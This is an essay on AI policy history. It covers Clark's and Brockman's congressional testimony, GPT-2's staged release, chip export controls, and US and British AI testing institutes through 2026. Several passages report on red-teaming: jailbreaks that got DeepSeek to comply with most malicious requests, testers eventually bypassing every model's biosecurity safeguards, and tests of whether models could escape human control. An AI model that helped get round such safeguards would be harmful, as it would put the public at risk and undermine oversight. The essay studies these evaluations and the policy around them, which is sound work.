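Clark and Brockman differed on how hard the technical problems were. Clark told the 2019 hearing that technical issues would in a sense be easier to deal with than social ones, whereas Brockman had said nobody knew how difficult AI safety would be. Clark may have meant only the errors he had just described, such as the elephant confusing an image classifier. They also seem to have trusted companies to different degrees. Brockman thought the problems of narrow AI were the ones companies had most incentive to fix. Clark wanted government to keep testing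 commercial products for bias, which would be less necessary if those incentives were strong.

This looks like one view fitted to different hearings, with some disagreement on minor points. Commercial caution is a weaker explanation for Clark's silence on AGI in 2019, since OpenAI sold no products. Clark gave that as a reason for his bluntness in a footnote to a passage on why companies are guarded with government, which is because they fear that officials without enough expertise will misunderstand them and make bad policy. He was blunt about the government's lack of expertise and about the failures of Google and IBM. It is easier to be blunt about other companies' products, but he also included OpenAI's burning boat.

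### Clark's language at Anthropic

By June 2025 Clark represented Anthropic, which sold AI. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) told the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party that the United States could win the race to build "powerful AI". He had used almost the same phrase in 2018, but now he explained that he meant systems far more capable than existing ones, like "a country of geniuses" in a data centre. This is much closer to Brockman's AGI than to the photo classifiers of 2019. Clark's earlier testimony had discussed the most advanced systems in an appendix, but his 2025 testimony began with them.

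In an interview for Semafor's *Beating China in AI is half the battle* (2025), Clark said that winning the race was "necessary but not sufficient", because the country also had to get safety right. He said there was "a whole pile of other work" to do. Brockman had advised policymakers to avoid an uncoordinated race, and OpenAI's Charter had promised to drop out of one under certain conditions.

The setting again explains part of the change, since the hearing's title included "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Clark had also supported American leadership in AI in 2018 and 2019, but calling victory necessary goes further. If a country must win, it can slow down for safety only when it is comfortably ahead, and a country unsure of its lead faces the pressure to gamble that Brockman had described.

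*Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, credits Clark with many helpful remarks at the 2025 hearing but complains that he "constantly pulled back from the brink" and emphasized lesser concerns. By the reasoning of his 2019 footnote, a witness has more reason to be careful when his company has products to protect. But Clark also avoided the subject of extinction in 2019, when OpenAI had nothing to sell and Sherman all but invited him to discuss it.

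## Why Clark preferred norms to export controls

In April 2018, Clark asked Congress for norms as well as measurement. Norms are shared expectations about acceptable conduct that the law does not enforce. He told Hurd's subcommittee that AI was developing too quickly for existing regulatory tools and that traditional arms control could not contain it. Seven years later, he testified on behalf of Anthropic, which wanted stricter export controls on AI chips.

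### What the norms were for

In his written statement, Clark said developers should "think twice" before releasing anything that others could easily use for harm, and should examine their own work with an "adversary mindset". At the hearing, he also called for norms on publication and safety research. He thought the United States was almost uniquely able to lead this effort, and that its norms could influence how other countries developed AI.

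Clark wrote that norms, once the field had settled on them, could also become "templates for law". For example, if eight of the ten largest laboratories already hired outsiders to attack their models before release, a legislature that wanted to require this could copy a procedure that works, and only two laboratories would have to change.

Under Clark's proposal, government would bring the different groups together and follow the norms in its own use of AI. He offered to help run a workshop in Washington on the malicious uses that worried members most. He considered the proposal's low cost an advantage.

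As evidence that norms could work, Clark wrote that when researchers exposed bias in a system, its operators usually made substantive changes without "hard laws". But a company with a biased product has customers and a reputation to lose, and someone making fake pornography may have neither. Clark's norms would therefore have to influence developers, who would keep dangerous tools from people who ignore norms. A single developer could defeat this by publishing a tool that the others had withheld.

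### Issa's question

Darrell Issa, a California Republican, asked Clark about the weaponization of AI. According to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform transcript, Issa said that AI tools disproportionately favoured American companies. He said the country had put strict export controls on dual-use technology when it held such an advantage in satellites and nuclear technology, but had not done so for AI. He asked whether the Commerce Department official responsible for exports needed specific authority over AI.

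Clark called this "a question of existential importance to, basically, the world", but he argued against export controls. He said that AI is software, "runs on consumer hardware", and uses mathematics that 17-year-olds learn in every country. Export and arms controls "do not really apply here", he said, because there was no specific thing to control. He instead proposed norms on acceptable uses, a shared understanding of AI safety, and tracking of capabilities, but admitted that "we don't have the right tool today".

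Issa then asked Clark to suppose that everyone who could write the most advanced algorithms lived in countries that "play nice in the sandbox". He asked whether government had a role in making sure that these developers built in safety mechanisms against clandestine use, and whether this was a social responsibility of companies like Facebook and Google. Clark agreed that developers had such a responsibility, and said that safety work should advance "in lockstep with capabilities". The next problem was getting everyone to use the safety tools. Clark said this would have two stages, but Issa interrupted before he could describe them.

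Issa pointed out that the United States had just sent its CIA director to meet Kim Jong-un, who couldn't be trusted with the tools he had obtained. "I might have a different view on the export controls", Issa said, then asked Shapiro about health records before Clark could reply.

North Korea is an awkward example for both Clark and Issa. As Issa implied, norms did not restrain Kim, but North Korea also built nuclear weapons despite strict controls on nuclear technology. Those controls did make the work slower and more expensive. Similar controls would be less effective for software, because anyone who obtains a copy can duplicate it in minutes.

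MeriTalk changed the context of Clark's phrase "existential importance." In the transcript, Clark uses it to stress the importance of a question about weapons and exports, and he does not refer to human extinction there. MeriTalk's article presents the phrase as an answer to a general question about whether current regulation is sufficient, and omits the export controls that Issa asked about. It also joins the phrase to a sentence about arms control from Clark's opening statement, which he delivered before Issa spoke. FedScoop's *Experts advise lawmakers on how to overcome AI’s ethical challenges* reports the exchange correctly. MeriTalk also likened Clark's proposal to a Geneva Convention with repercussions for misuse, although he had not proposed a treaty or penalties.

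### The Malicious Use report

Clark based part of his case on the report Connolly had read from, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). It considered how people might deliberately use AI to cause harm over the following five years. Clark is third of its 26 authors, who are listed in order of contribution.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* made four main recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, and avoid measures that impede research unless the benefits justify them. Researchers should let the risk of misuse influence what they work on, and alert the relevant people when they foresee a harmful application. The field should borrow methods from areas with more experience of dual use, such as computer security. It should also bring more kinds of people into the discussion.

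The authors asked questions about how to publish research but did not settle on a rule. Researchers might assess a result's risks before publishing it, or share it only with organisations they trust. A company might let customers use a system over the internet without giving them the code. This would let the company limit how fast they use it and prohibit abuse, but it would also concentrate power in the company. The authors warned that firms could use fear of misuse as an excuse for secrecy meant to protect their competitive position.

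Clark told Issa that there was no specific thing to control, but a report he had written with Brundage and others, published two months earlier, was less dismissive of controls. They doubted that restricting code alone would fully succeed, because some people would not comply and others with enough resources could steal the code. In an appendix, however, they suggested monitoring computing hardware, much as governments monitor fissile material and chemical plants. A public database of where the hardware was would be useful if governments later wanted "enforceable limitations" on its use. They offered this only as a subject for research, and worried that it might encourage a wasteful race for computing power.

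### GPT-2 as a trial

In February 2019 OpenAI tested a publication norm on its own work. It had trained GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. GPT-2 could continue an opening coherently for a page or more, though it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

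In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which Clark and Dario Amodei wrote with others, OpenAI said that people might use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It therefore withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and released a paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text. OpenAI called this an experiment and was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some other researchers could reproduce the model, so withholding it would at best gain time.

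Over the next nine months OpenAI released larger versions, a procedure it called staged release.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Concern about misuse of the full model |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Many others could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | 50% | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
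| November | 1,558 million | 100% | "No strong evidence of misuse so far" |

OpenAI also gave outside researchers early access to the larger GPT-2 models. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Cornell researchers asked people how credible GPT-2's articles were. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said that the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model. But a laboratory that reasons this way can reach a very convincing model through a series of small increases, none of which looks dangerous.

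The delay did not produce a reliable defence either. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, and OpenAI considered that too low for the detector to be used alone. If it also wrongly flagged 5 percent of human writing, then on a website with a million posts, 10,000 of them synthetic, it would flag 9,500 synthetic posts and 49,500 human ones. About five out of six flagged posts would be human-written.

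Staged release had some success as a norm. OpenAI reported in August that the software company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had adopted similar approaches. OpenAI concluded that coordination is "difficult, but possible". But the chip company Nvidia had by then trained a model five times the size of GPT-2, and in November OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models than its own.

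Critics disagreed about whether OpenAI should have withheld anything. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release but didn't claim to know the answer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, took no side on release but objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up.

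Clark later accepted much of the criticism. In *Import AI 375*, an issue of his newsletter, Clark (2024) wrote that the misuses OpenAI predicted had all happened, but mostly with far better systems that came out much later. He also wrote that OpenAI had done too few experiments to support its claims. For example, it had tested synthetic news articles against real ones but had done no experiment on impersonation. He suspected that withholding GPT-2 had led to more copies of it, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. He still stood by one recommendation from 2019, that governments should measure AI.

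In 2025, OpenAI also argued that its fears about GPT-2 had been overblown, and attributed them partly to a belief among its staff that AGI would arrive in one sudden leap, according to Fortune (2025). Miles Brundage, first author of the Malicious Use report and OpenAI's former policy lead, accused the company of rewriting its history. The record supports him, since OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps, which fits poorly with preparing for a single leap. The absence of observed misuse during the release is weak evidence that caution was unnecessary, because OpenAI withheld the most capable version for most of that time.

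### The deepfake hearing

In June 2019, while staged release was still under way, Clark presented it to the House Intelligence Committee in his testimony on deepfakes. He described it and the research partnerships as prototypes of "new norms" that OpenAI hoped to spread. He also suggested funding studies of how fields such as gene editing and nuclear research anticipate misuse.

Deepfakes supported Clark's argument that AI is hard to control. A desktop computer with a powerful graphics card was enough to make them, and he found many free tools online while preparing his testimony. The same techniques helped researchers analyse health data and design bridges. He therefore looked for controls on what surrounded the technology rather than on the technology itself. For instance, making it harder for criminals to fake their phone numbers could help fight scams that use synthetic voices.

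Social media companies could verify that a video came straight from a phone's camera, and label other material as of unknown origin. Editing software could keep a log of changes. Government could fund research on detection, teach people about AI and convene experts to agree on ways of measuring fake media. Clark suspected that large-scale regulation would become necessary as the technology improved, but thought better information should come first.

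The committee's chairman, Adam Schiff, had opened with a misleading clip of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House. The Register (2019) pointed out that nobody had used machine learning to make it. Neither norms for AI researchers nor export controls on AI would have done anything about that clip, though a label from the platform might have helped.

### The hardware Clark left out

Clark told Issa that AI runs on consumer hardware. This was true of deepfakes but already false of the largest training runs. A graphics card performing 100 trillion operations a second without a break could repeat the training of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, in about an hour and a half. It would need about 63 years for AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind had published six months before the hearing, and more than 6,000 years for GPT-4. Clark co-authored OpenAI's study of this growth in computing, which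 came out four weeks after he testified.

Developers of the most advanced models need thousands of specialised chips. Few companies can make these, and customs officers can stop chip shipments but not the spread of ideas published in textbooks. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China.

Clark's argument still applies to finished models. Training a model takes far more computing power than answering a question with it, so someone who steals or downloads a model can use it with much less hardware than its developer needed to train it. Chip controls make advanced models harder to build, but they do not stop anyone from copying them.

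### Anthropic's case for chip controls

Anthropic has supported these controls repeatedly. In January 2025 Dario Amodei argued in an essay that the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made them more important. In March the company sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan, which included restricting the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. It also wanted to lower the number of advanced chips that a buyer in many other countries could import without a licence. The limit was then equivalent to about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100s, so ten front companies could have collected 17,000. Anthropic repeated the request in April and asked for more money for enforcement.

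Clark also supported chip controls in his June 2025 testimony to the select committee. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), another witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, said reports of large-scale smuggling showed "very glaring gaps" in the controls. He urged Congress to pass one bill requiring chips to contain a means of verifying their location, and another to stop Chinese users from renting restricted chips through cloud companies.

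After the hearing, Seth Moulton of Massachusetts asked which international norms on military AI should be non-negotiable. Clark (2025) began his answer in *Questions for the Record* with Anthropic's commitment to building systems that are "reliable, interpretable, and steerable".

Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, told a Senate committee that the Trump administration had blocked sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed course in July. In December the administration decided to allow sales of the more powerful H200. Amodei responded in January 2026 by comparing such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, the country Issa had used to make his point to Clark.

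### Objections to the controls

Smuggling and cloud rental weaken the controls but don't make them useless. A developer that smuggles chips pays more for them, cannot rely on the supply and may struggle to gather enough in one place. Better enforcement would strengthen the controls, and the two bills Beall supported might too.

A more serious objection is that China will make its own chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has called the controls a failure and argues that they encourage Chinese competitors. Clark's newsletter, Import AI, reported in 2025 that Huawei had trained a model on more than 8,000 of its Ascend chips. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party replies that China still cannot make the most advanced chips at the scale or quality it needs. Both sides can be right, since controls may hold China back for years while guaranteeing its chipmakers a market.

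China can also retaliate by restricting rare earths and magnets, which American industry needs. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security policy, told a Senate committee that any arrangement to maintain those supplies would last only until China could make the advanced technologies itself. He also cited Xi Jinping's admission that China lacked "key core technologies". If so, the controls exploit a real weakness, but one that China's leaders have a strong incentive to remove. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so Congress should check its case against evidence from people without that interest.

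Clark may never have explained why he changed his position. His 2024 essay on GPT-2 reassessed his earlier views at length but did not discuss chip controls, and parts of it count against them, such as his warning that governments rarely give back powers once they have them. Two years later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models.

Clark also argued in the essay that nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in half a decade. He roughly estimated that training GPT-2 cost $50,000 in 2019 and $250 five years later, a 200-fold fall, or about 2.9-fold a year. If costs kept falling at that rate, a Chinese developer limited to a tenth of its American rival's computing power could match the rival's current model in a little over two years.

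By then the same savings would have helped the American developer build a better model. So chip controls can help a country stay ahead even if Clark was right that they cannot keep a given capability from spreading. But Issa had asked about weapons, which can remain dangerous even when the other side has better ones.

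## What the US government built, 2018–2026

Hurd had promised the recommendations within weeks, but they took five months. He and Kelly released them in a white paper on 25 September 2018, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Chairman Hurd and Ranking Member Kelly Release New Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

### What the subcommittee took from Clark

In *Rise of the Machines*, Hurd and Kelly (2018) took a position on measurement close to Clark's. They wrote that a widely agreed standard for measuring the safety and security of AI products should "precede any new regulations". They thought NIST could play a key role in developing such standards, and that data from the AI Index would provide historical context. They also wanted a Grand Challenge like DARPA's. No vehicle got further than 7.5 miles in DARPA's first contest for self-driving cars, but eighteen months later five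 finished a 132-mile course.

They left out much of the rest, including reviving the OTA, putting one agency in charge of measurement, funding measurement for the long term, and Clark's norms for researchers. Their chief recommendation was more federal spending on research. On jobs, they cited one study that put 14 percent of jobs in developed countries at high risk of automation and another that put 47 percent of American employment at risk. The gap between those estimates lends some support to Clark's request for better data. They recommended more training and education.

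Clark wanted measurement to inform Congress and give early warning of harm, but Hurd and Kelly's white paper made it a condition that regulators must meet before they write new rules. The standard must also be "widely agreed upon", so a large company can delay a rule by continuing to object to the standard. Shapiro, who wanted light regulation, had more reason to be pleased with this than Clark did.

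It is hard to say how much of it came from Clark. Hurd and Kelly cite seven hearing witnesses by name, and he is not one of them. They do name OpenAI as a co-author of the report on malicious use, and they quote that report's warning about cyberattacks, which Kelly had read aloud in April. This documents OpenAI's influence, but on a subject other than measurement. Clark probably helped on measurement too, since he raised the idea at the hearing and Buchanan and Shapiro endorsed it. But the Obama administration had already made standards a priority in its 2016 plan for AI research, as Lipinski reminded the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology in June 2018. On the day Brockman testified, Comstock introduced her bill to give NIST more AI work, so his testimony cannot have prompted it. Hurd joined OpenAI's board in 2021, too late for that to explain the white paper.

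### What happened to each proposal

| Proposal | Status in late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A lead agency for measuring AI | Partly done | NIST received AI duties by law and now houses a testing centre, but the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as most dangerous |
| A revived OTA | Not done | Congress never restored its funding and enlarged the GAO's technology work instead |
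| Prize competitions | Partly done | Medicare's agency and DARPA each ran a large one |
| A bias test suite | Partly done | NIST tests face recognition by demographic group, but has no general suite |
| Openness about government use of AI | Partly done | Civilian agencies publish inventories, with gaps |
| Data on jobs | Partly done | The Census Bureau surveys firms' use of AI, but forecasts remain poor |
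| International coordination through measurement | Partly done | Government testing institutes share methods and run joint exercises |

The most important law was the National AI Initiative Act, which took effect on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence bill that Congress passed over Donald Trump's veto. It created a White House office to coordinate AI research and an advisory committee, on which Clark later sat. It required NIST to support standards for trustworthy AI, including ways to test for bias, and to write a framework for managing AI risks. It authorised about $391 million for NIST's AI work over five years, rising from $64 million in the first year to $93.7 million in the fifth. These amounts are upper limits, and Congress votes the actual money separately each year.

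The Act came from the House Science Committee, which had heard both Brockman and Clark. Clark may have influenced the details, but the committee had decided to legislate before he testified in 2019. Baird announced its plan for a national AI strategy bill at the start of Clark's hearing.

The OTA came closest to returning that same year. Congress had never repealed the law that created the office, so reviving it required only funding. House appropriators put $6 million for it in a spending bill, but the money was dropped in negotiations with the Senate. A review that Congress commissioned from the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening the GAO and the Congressional Research Service instead of reviving the OTA.

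The GAO had already set up a larger science and technology team in January 2019. Persons, who had testified beside Brockman, helped lead it. The team writes full technology assessments and two-page explainers, which partly address Foster's complaint that the GAO had taken a year to report what its experts said. In 2021 it published a framework for auditing government AI, with questions about who is responsible for a system, where its data came from, how well it performs and who monitors it. The GAO can do much of what Clark admired in the OTA, but it is an auditor with many other duties, and nobody there has the job of forecasting AI progress.

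### Competitions, inventories and surveys

A year after Hurd asked Clark how to judge an AI contest on Medicare data, the agency that runs Medicare launched one. The contest offered up to $1.65 million and drew more than 300 entrants. They had to predict which patients would have unplanned hospital admissions or adverse events, and judges also considered whether doctors could understand the predictions. Predicting these outcomes is a better objective than the waiting times Clark had suggested. But the contest did not cover Hurd's subject, overpayments, and the timing alone doesn't show that the hearing led to it.

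DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, was closer to what Clark had in mind. Teams built systems to find and repair flaws in widely used software. In the final, the systems found 77 percent of the flaws the organisers had planted, up from 37 percent in the semi-final a year earlier, and repaired 61 percent. They also found 18 real flaws. DARPA had held a similar contest before Clark testified, so it probably did not need his advice to hold this one.

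The result, in August 2025, was a public, measured sign that AI was becoming very good at finding weaknesses in software. This was the kind of early warning Clark had hoped for, but the White House did not issue its order on the subject until June 2026, after a company had announced a model with alarming hacking abilities.

The government has become more open about its own AI since 2019. Trump ordered civilian agencies in December 2020 to list the AI systems they use, and Congress put the requirement into law two years later. The requirement excludes military and intelligence systems. In 2023, the GAO found that 20 of the 23 agencies it examined had reported about 1,200 current or planned uses, but 15 of those 20 had given incomplete or inaccurate information. Academics can now learn that an agency uses a system without relying on a leak, as Clark complained they had to, but they often can't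 learn how well the system works.

On jobs, the Census Bureau began asking businesses in September 2023 whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and has repeated the survey every two weeks. At first, fewer than 4 percent did. Clark had been unable to collect this kind of continuous deployment data for the AI Index. The Initiative Act also commissioned a National Academies study of AI and the workforce, which appeared in late 2024 and called for better data. The number Sherrill had asked for in 2019 was still unavailable five years later.

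### NIST's framework

NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides the work into four functions. An organisation first decides who is responsible for AI risks (govern), then works out where it will use a system and whom that could harm (map). It then chooses tests and records the results (measure), and decides what to do about the risks it has found (manage).

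The framework sets no pass mark, and NIST left each organisation to choose its own tests and decide how much risk to accept. Suppose one hospital checks how often a diagnostic tool misses cancer in its own patients, and another relies on the vendor's score on a public benchmark. Both can say they follow the framework, but a patient cannot compare their results. Hurd and Kelly had wanted a widely agreed standard for measurement, but NIST produced an agreed procedure for thinking about it. That procedure is useful to a hospital that had none, but it gives a regulator little to enforce.

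Bias testing has been patchier. NIST still tests commercial face recognition systems, including their error rates for different demographic groups, but it has not built the general suite of bias tests that Clark described. The closest thing is an agreement, listed by NIST, under which its AI centre helps the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI during procurement. The agreement does not itself require bias tests, but it could give them some force, because a vendor that failed one would lose a sale.

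### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, in November 2023. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for its first full year. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published both evaluations. Many other leading developers have since joined the voluntary testing, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank.

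The institute was the first American body that really resembled Clark's proposal, because it tested the most advanced systems and published some information about the results. Its immediate causes were alarm after ChatGPT's release and Biden's 2023 order on AI, and by then many people wanted government testing. Anthropic lobbied for the institute's funding, but no comparable records connect the institute to the hearings of 2018 and 2019.

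On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes his complaint that censorship and regulations had been "used under the guise of national security". The centre kept its testing work, and the Commerce Department told it to develop evaluation methods with the military and intelligence agencies and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. CAISI therefore has the same conflict of interest as the body in Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 proposal.

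The centre's later publications are largely about Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models it tested. NIST's list of the centre's publications also includes work on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two 2026 models from the Chinese company Z.ai. Besides national rivalry, one reason for this focus is that anyone can download these models and test them without the developer's permission, while an American company that lends out an unreleased model will usually want the details kept private.

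By October 2026 the centre had a new name, given in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It remains industry's main contact in government for testing commercial systems. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, describes it as a "tiny" division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The claim about publishing may be slightly too strong, since NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people to do dangerous things, though guidance on how to test models does not replace test results.

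### The British institute

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in the same month that the United States set up its own, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The British institute had about £66 million (about $85 million) a year in 2025. The American institute started with at most $10 million, though the US economy is roughly eight times the size of Britain's.

The institute tests whether models can help someone hack computers or make biological or chemical weapons, whether the models' safeguards hold, and whether the models could escape human control. Developers give it access voluntarily, often before release and sometimes to versions with the safeguards removed. Removing the safeguards lets testers find out whether a model is able to fulfil dangerous requests that it would otherwise refuse.

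In December 2025 it published a report on trends across more than 30 models. The best models completed about 10 percent of its apprentice-level hacking tasks in early 2024 and about half in 2025. For two models released six months apart, the time testers needed to find a general way round the safeguards against biological misuse rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours. The testers eventually broke the safeguards of every system they tested.

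This is close to the regular public measurement of trends as well as single results that Clark described to Congress. It also resembles his 2021 paper with Whittlestone, who was working in Britain, but that is weak evidence of influence because so many people were proposing similar bodies by 2023. The institute's main weakness is that it cannot make a company hand over a model or delay its release, and the 2021 paper's proposal had the same weakness.

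Brockman had hoped that government measurement teams would talk to their foreign counterparts, and they now do. The institutes formed an international network in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, and has published advice on evaluation, as NIST notes. British and American testers have also continued to run joint exercises. Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up its own institute. LawAI, a legal research group, traces that decision to a commitment Germany made at the 2024 Seoul summit, which was unrelated to OpenAI's testimony.

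### How testing became linked to release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to design a testing system with these parts:

- A classified benchmark measures how capable models are at hacking. The director of the NSA uses it to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models".
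- A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered.
- A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to other "trusted partners".
- The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

All of this is voluntary, and the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing". NIST, which Clark had wanted as the lead agency, is only one of the bodies to be consulted, and it was added late. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, reports that a May draft left the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, out of the consultation. That draft also gave the government 90 days with each model, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14.

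On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and its publicly available version, Fable. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic withdrew the models altogether, presumably because it is difficult to keep foreigners out of a product that anyone can sign up for. The models returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) in the legal publication Lawfare.

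On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said that the government had asked it to. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a wide release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner and published by the Center for American Progress, describes these events and argues that the programme is voluntary "in name only". The Center is close to the Democrats, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the other side of politics, reached much the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's restricted launch.

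A developer can feel compelled to delay a launch even without a legal order. Suppose a two-week delay would cost it $50 million, and a forced withdrawal after launch would cost $300 million. It should accept the delay if it thinks refusing carries more than a one-in-six chance of a forced withdrawal. After 12 June, no developer could be sure the chance was lower.

The government tied measurement to permission in two steps. In 2024 a company could lend its model to the institute and still release it when it liked. The 2026 order attached the tests to a waiting period and gave the government a say in who got the model first. The export controls then showed what might happen to a company that displeased the government. According to Just Security, a legal forum, the president could not create a licensing system without a statute, and courts would have blocked an attempt. The Commerce Department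 used an existing statute meant for a different purpose.

The decision to restrict Mythos and Fable seems to have involved surprisingly little measurement. The Commerce Department acted seven weeks before the agencies' 1 August deadline for producing their benchmark. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary. It was apparently a response to a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, and was not based on a formal testing process or agreed threshold.

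The government may still have been right to act. Conner accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Clark had wanted government to act on early warnings but had assumed the evidence would come first. Without a known threshold, a company cannot tell what it must fix, and nobody outside government can tell whether officials acted because of danger or because they were already in a legal fight with Anthropic over its work for the Pentagon.

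The James Madison Institute prefers a milder arrangement in which companies give CAISI new models a few weeks before release and officials respond to any threats through existing channels. This would need no new law and would keep testing separate from permission to release. The company would make the final decision on whether to release a model, even when the test results are bad.

### The unpublished framework

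The White House finished the voluntary framework in August but has not released it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. Conner points out that the public doesn't know which models it covers, who may read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If the framework does stop them, the British institute could lose the early access that much of its work depends on.

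Demand to become a trusted partner is strong, but even companies have struggled to understand the programme, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A voluntary deal with American developers was unlikely to bind Chinese ones, but this gap lets an attacker avoid the whole system by using a slightly weaker open model.

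The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued. In September the government sent 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that they revealed very little. The two sides agreed on a narrower request that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration then declined to produce the key documents.

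Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of the 30 records, totaling 60 pages, that it withheld. The list includes the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government cited exemptions for classified information, for material that other laws protect, and for privileged internal documents such as drafts and legal advice. The last exemption suits a finished policy less well than it suits the draft of the executive order that is also on the list, because courts generally expect agencies to disclose the rules they apply.

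Some secrecy is reasonable, since developers could game a published hacking test and attackers might learn from it. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish who decides, by when, on what kind of evidence, and how a company can object. Classified scores under an unpublished procedure cannot have the effect Clark described to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform in April 2018, when he said that measuring AI and "articulating that back" to citizens could make its development feel like a shared national effort.

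The government's AI testers are also moving closer to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and report to Trump's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had invited those two to help manage the centre six months earlier. A White House official cited coordination problems, which is plausible given how many agencies are involved. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had been told to report informally to a White House office. The same people could then influence both a model's test results and the decision on its release.

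Congress has not filled the gap. Several senators have written to the administration to ask what the framework contains. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to hold hearings and pass a law that would let the executive branch temporarily restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

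## Anthropic's requests, from funding NIST to required disclosure

Anthropic wants Congress to pass a law too, though its first request was much smaller. In September 2022 Clark asked a Senate committee for money to measure AI, as he had asked the House when he worked for OpenAI, but he did not ask for any requirements on developers. By June 2026 Anthropic wanted a law that would make large developers test their models, publish the results and let outsiders check them.

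### Three requests and one new model

People often use the word "testing" for three different things that Anthropic has requested:

- Government measurement, in which an agency studies AI systems for its own information.
- Third-party testing before release, in which someone other than the developer examines a model before customers can use it.
- Required disclosure, in which the law makes developers report what they know about their own models.

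Suppose a developer has a new model that can complete 70 of 100 hacking tasks. Its safeguards make it refuse most of them, so a customer can get it to complete only 15. The developer's own staff have been using the unrestricted version for three months.

A government agency that tests the model through an ordinary customer account will record a score of 15. If the previous model scored 12 when tested the same way, the agency will report slow progress, even if the underlying ability has doubled. A third-party tester with early access to the unrestricted version would find the score of 70, and might also find that a skilled user can get around the safeguards in six hours. The developer could then fix the safeguards before release, but the public would learn of the problem only if the tester's contract allowed it to publish.

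Required disclosure could put both scores on the public record, along with the three months of internal use, which the agency and the outside tester might never have heard about. But these would be the developer's own results, so if it had not checked whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, it would have nothing to disclose on that subject.

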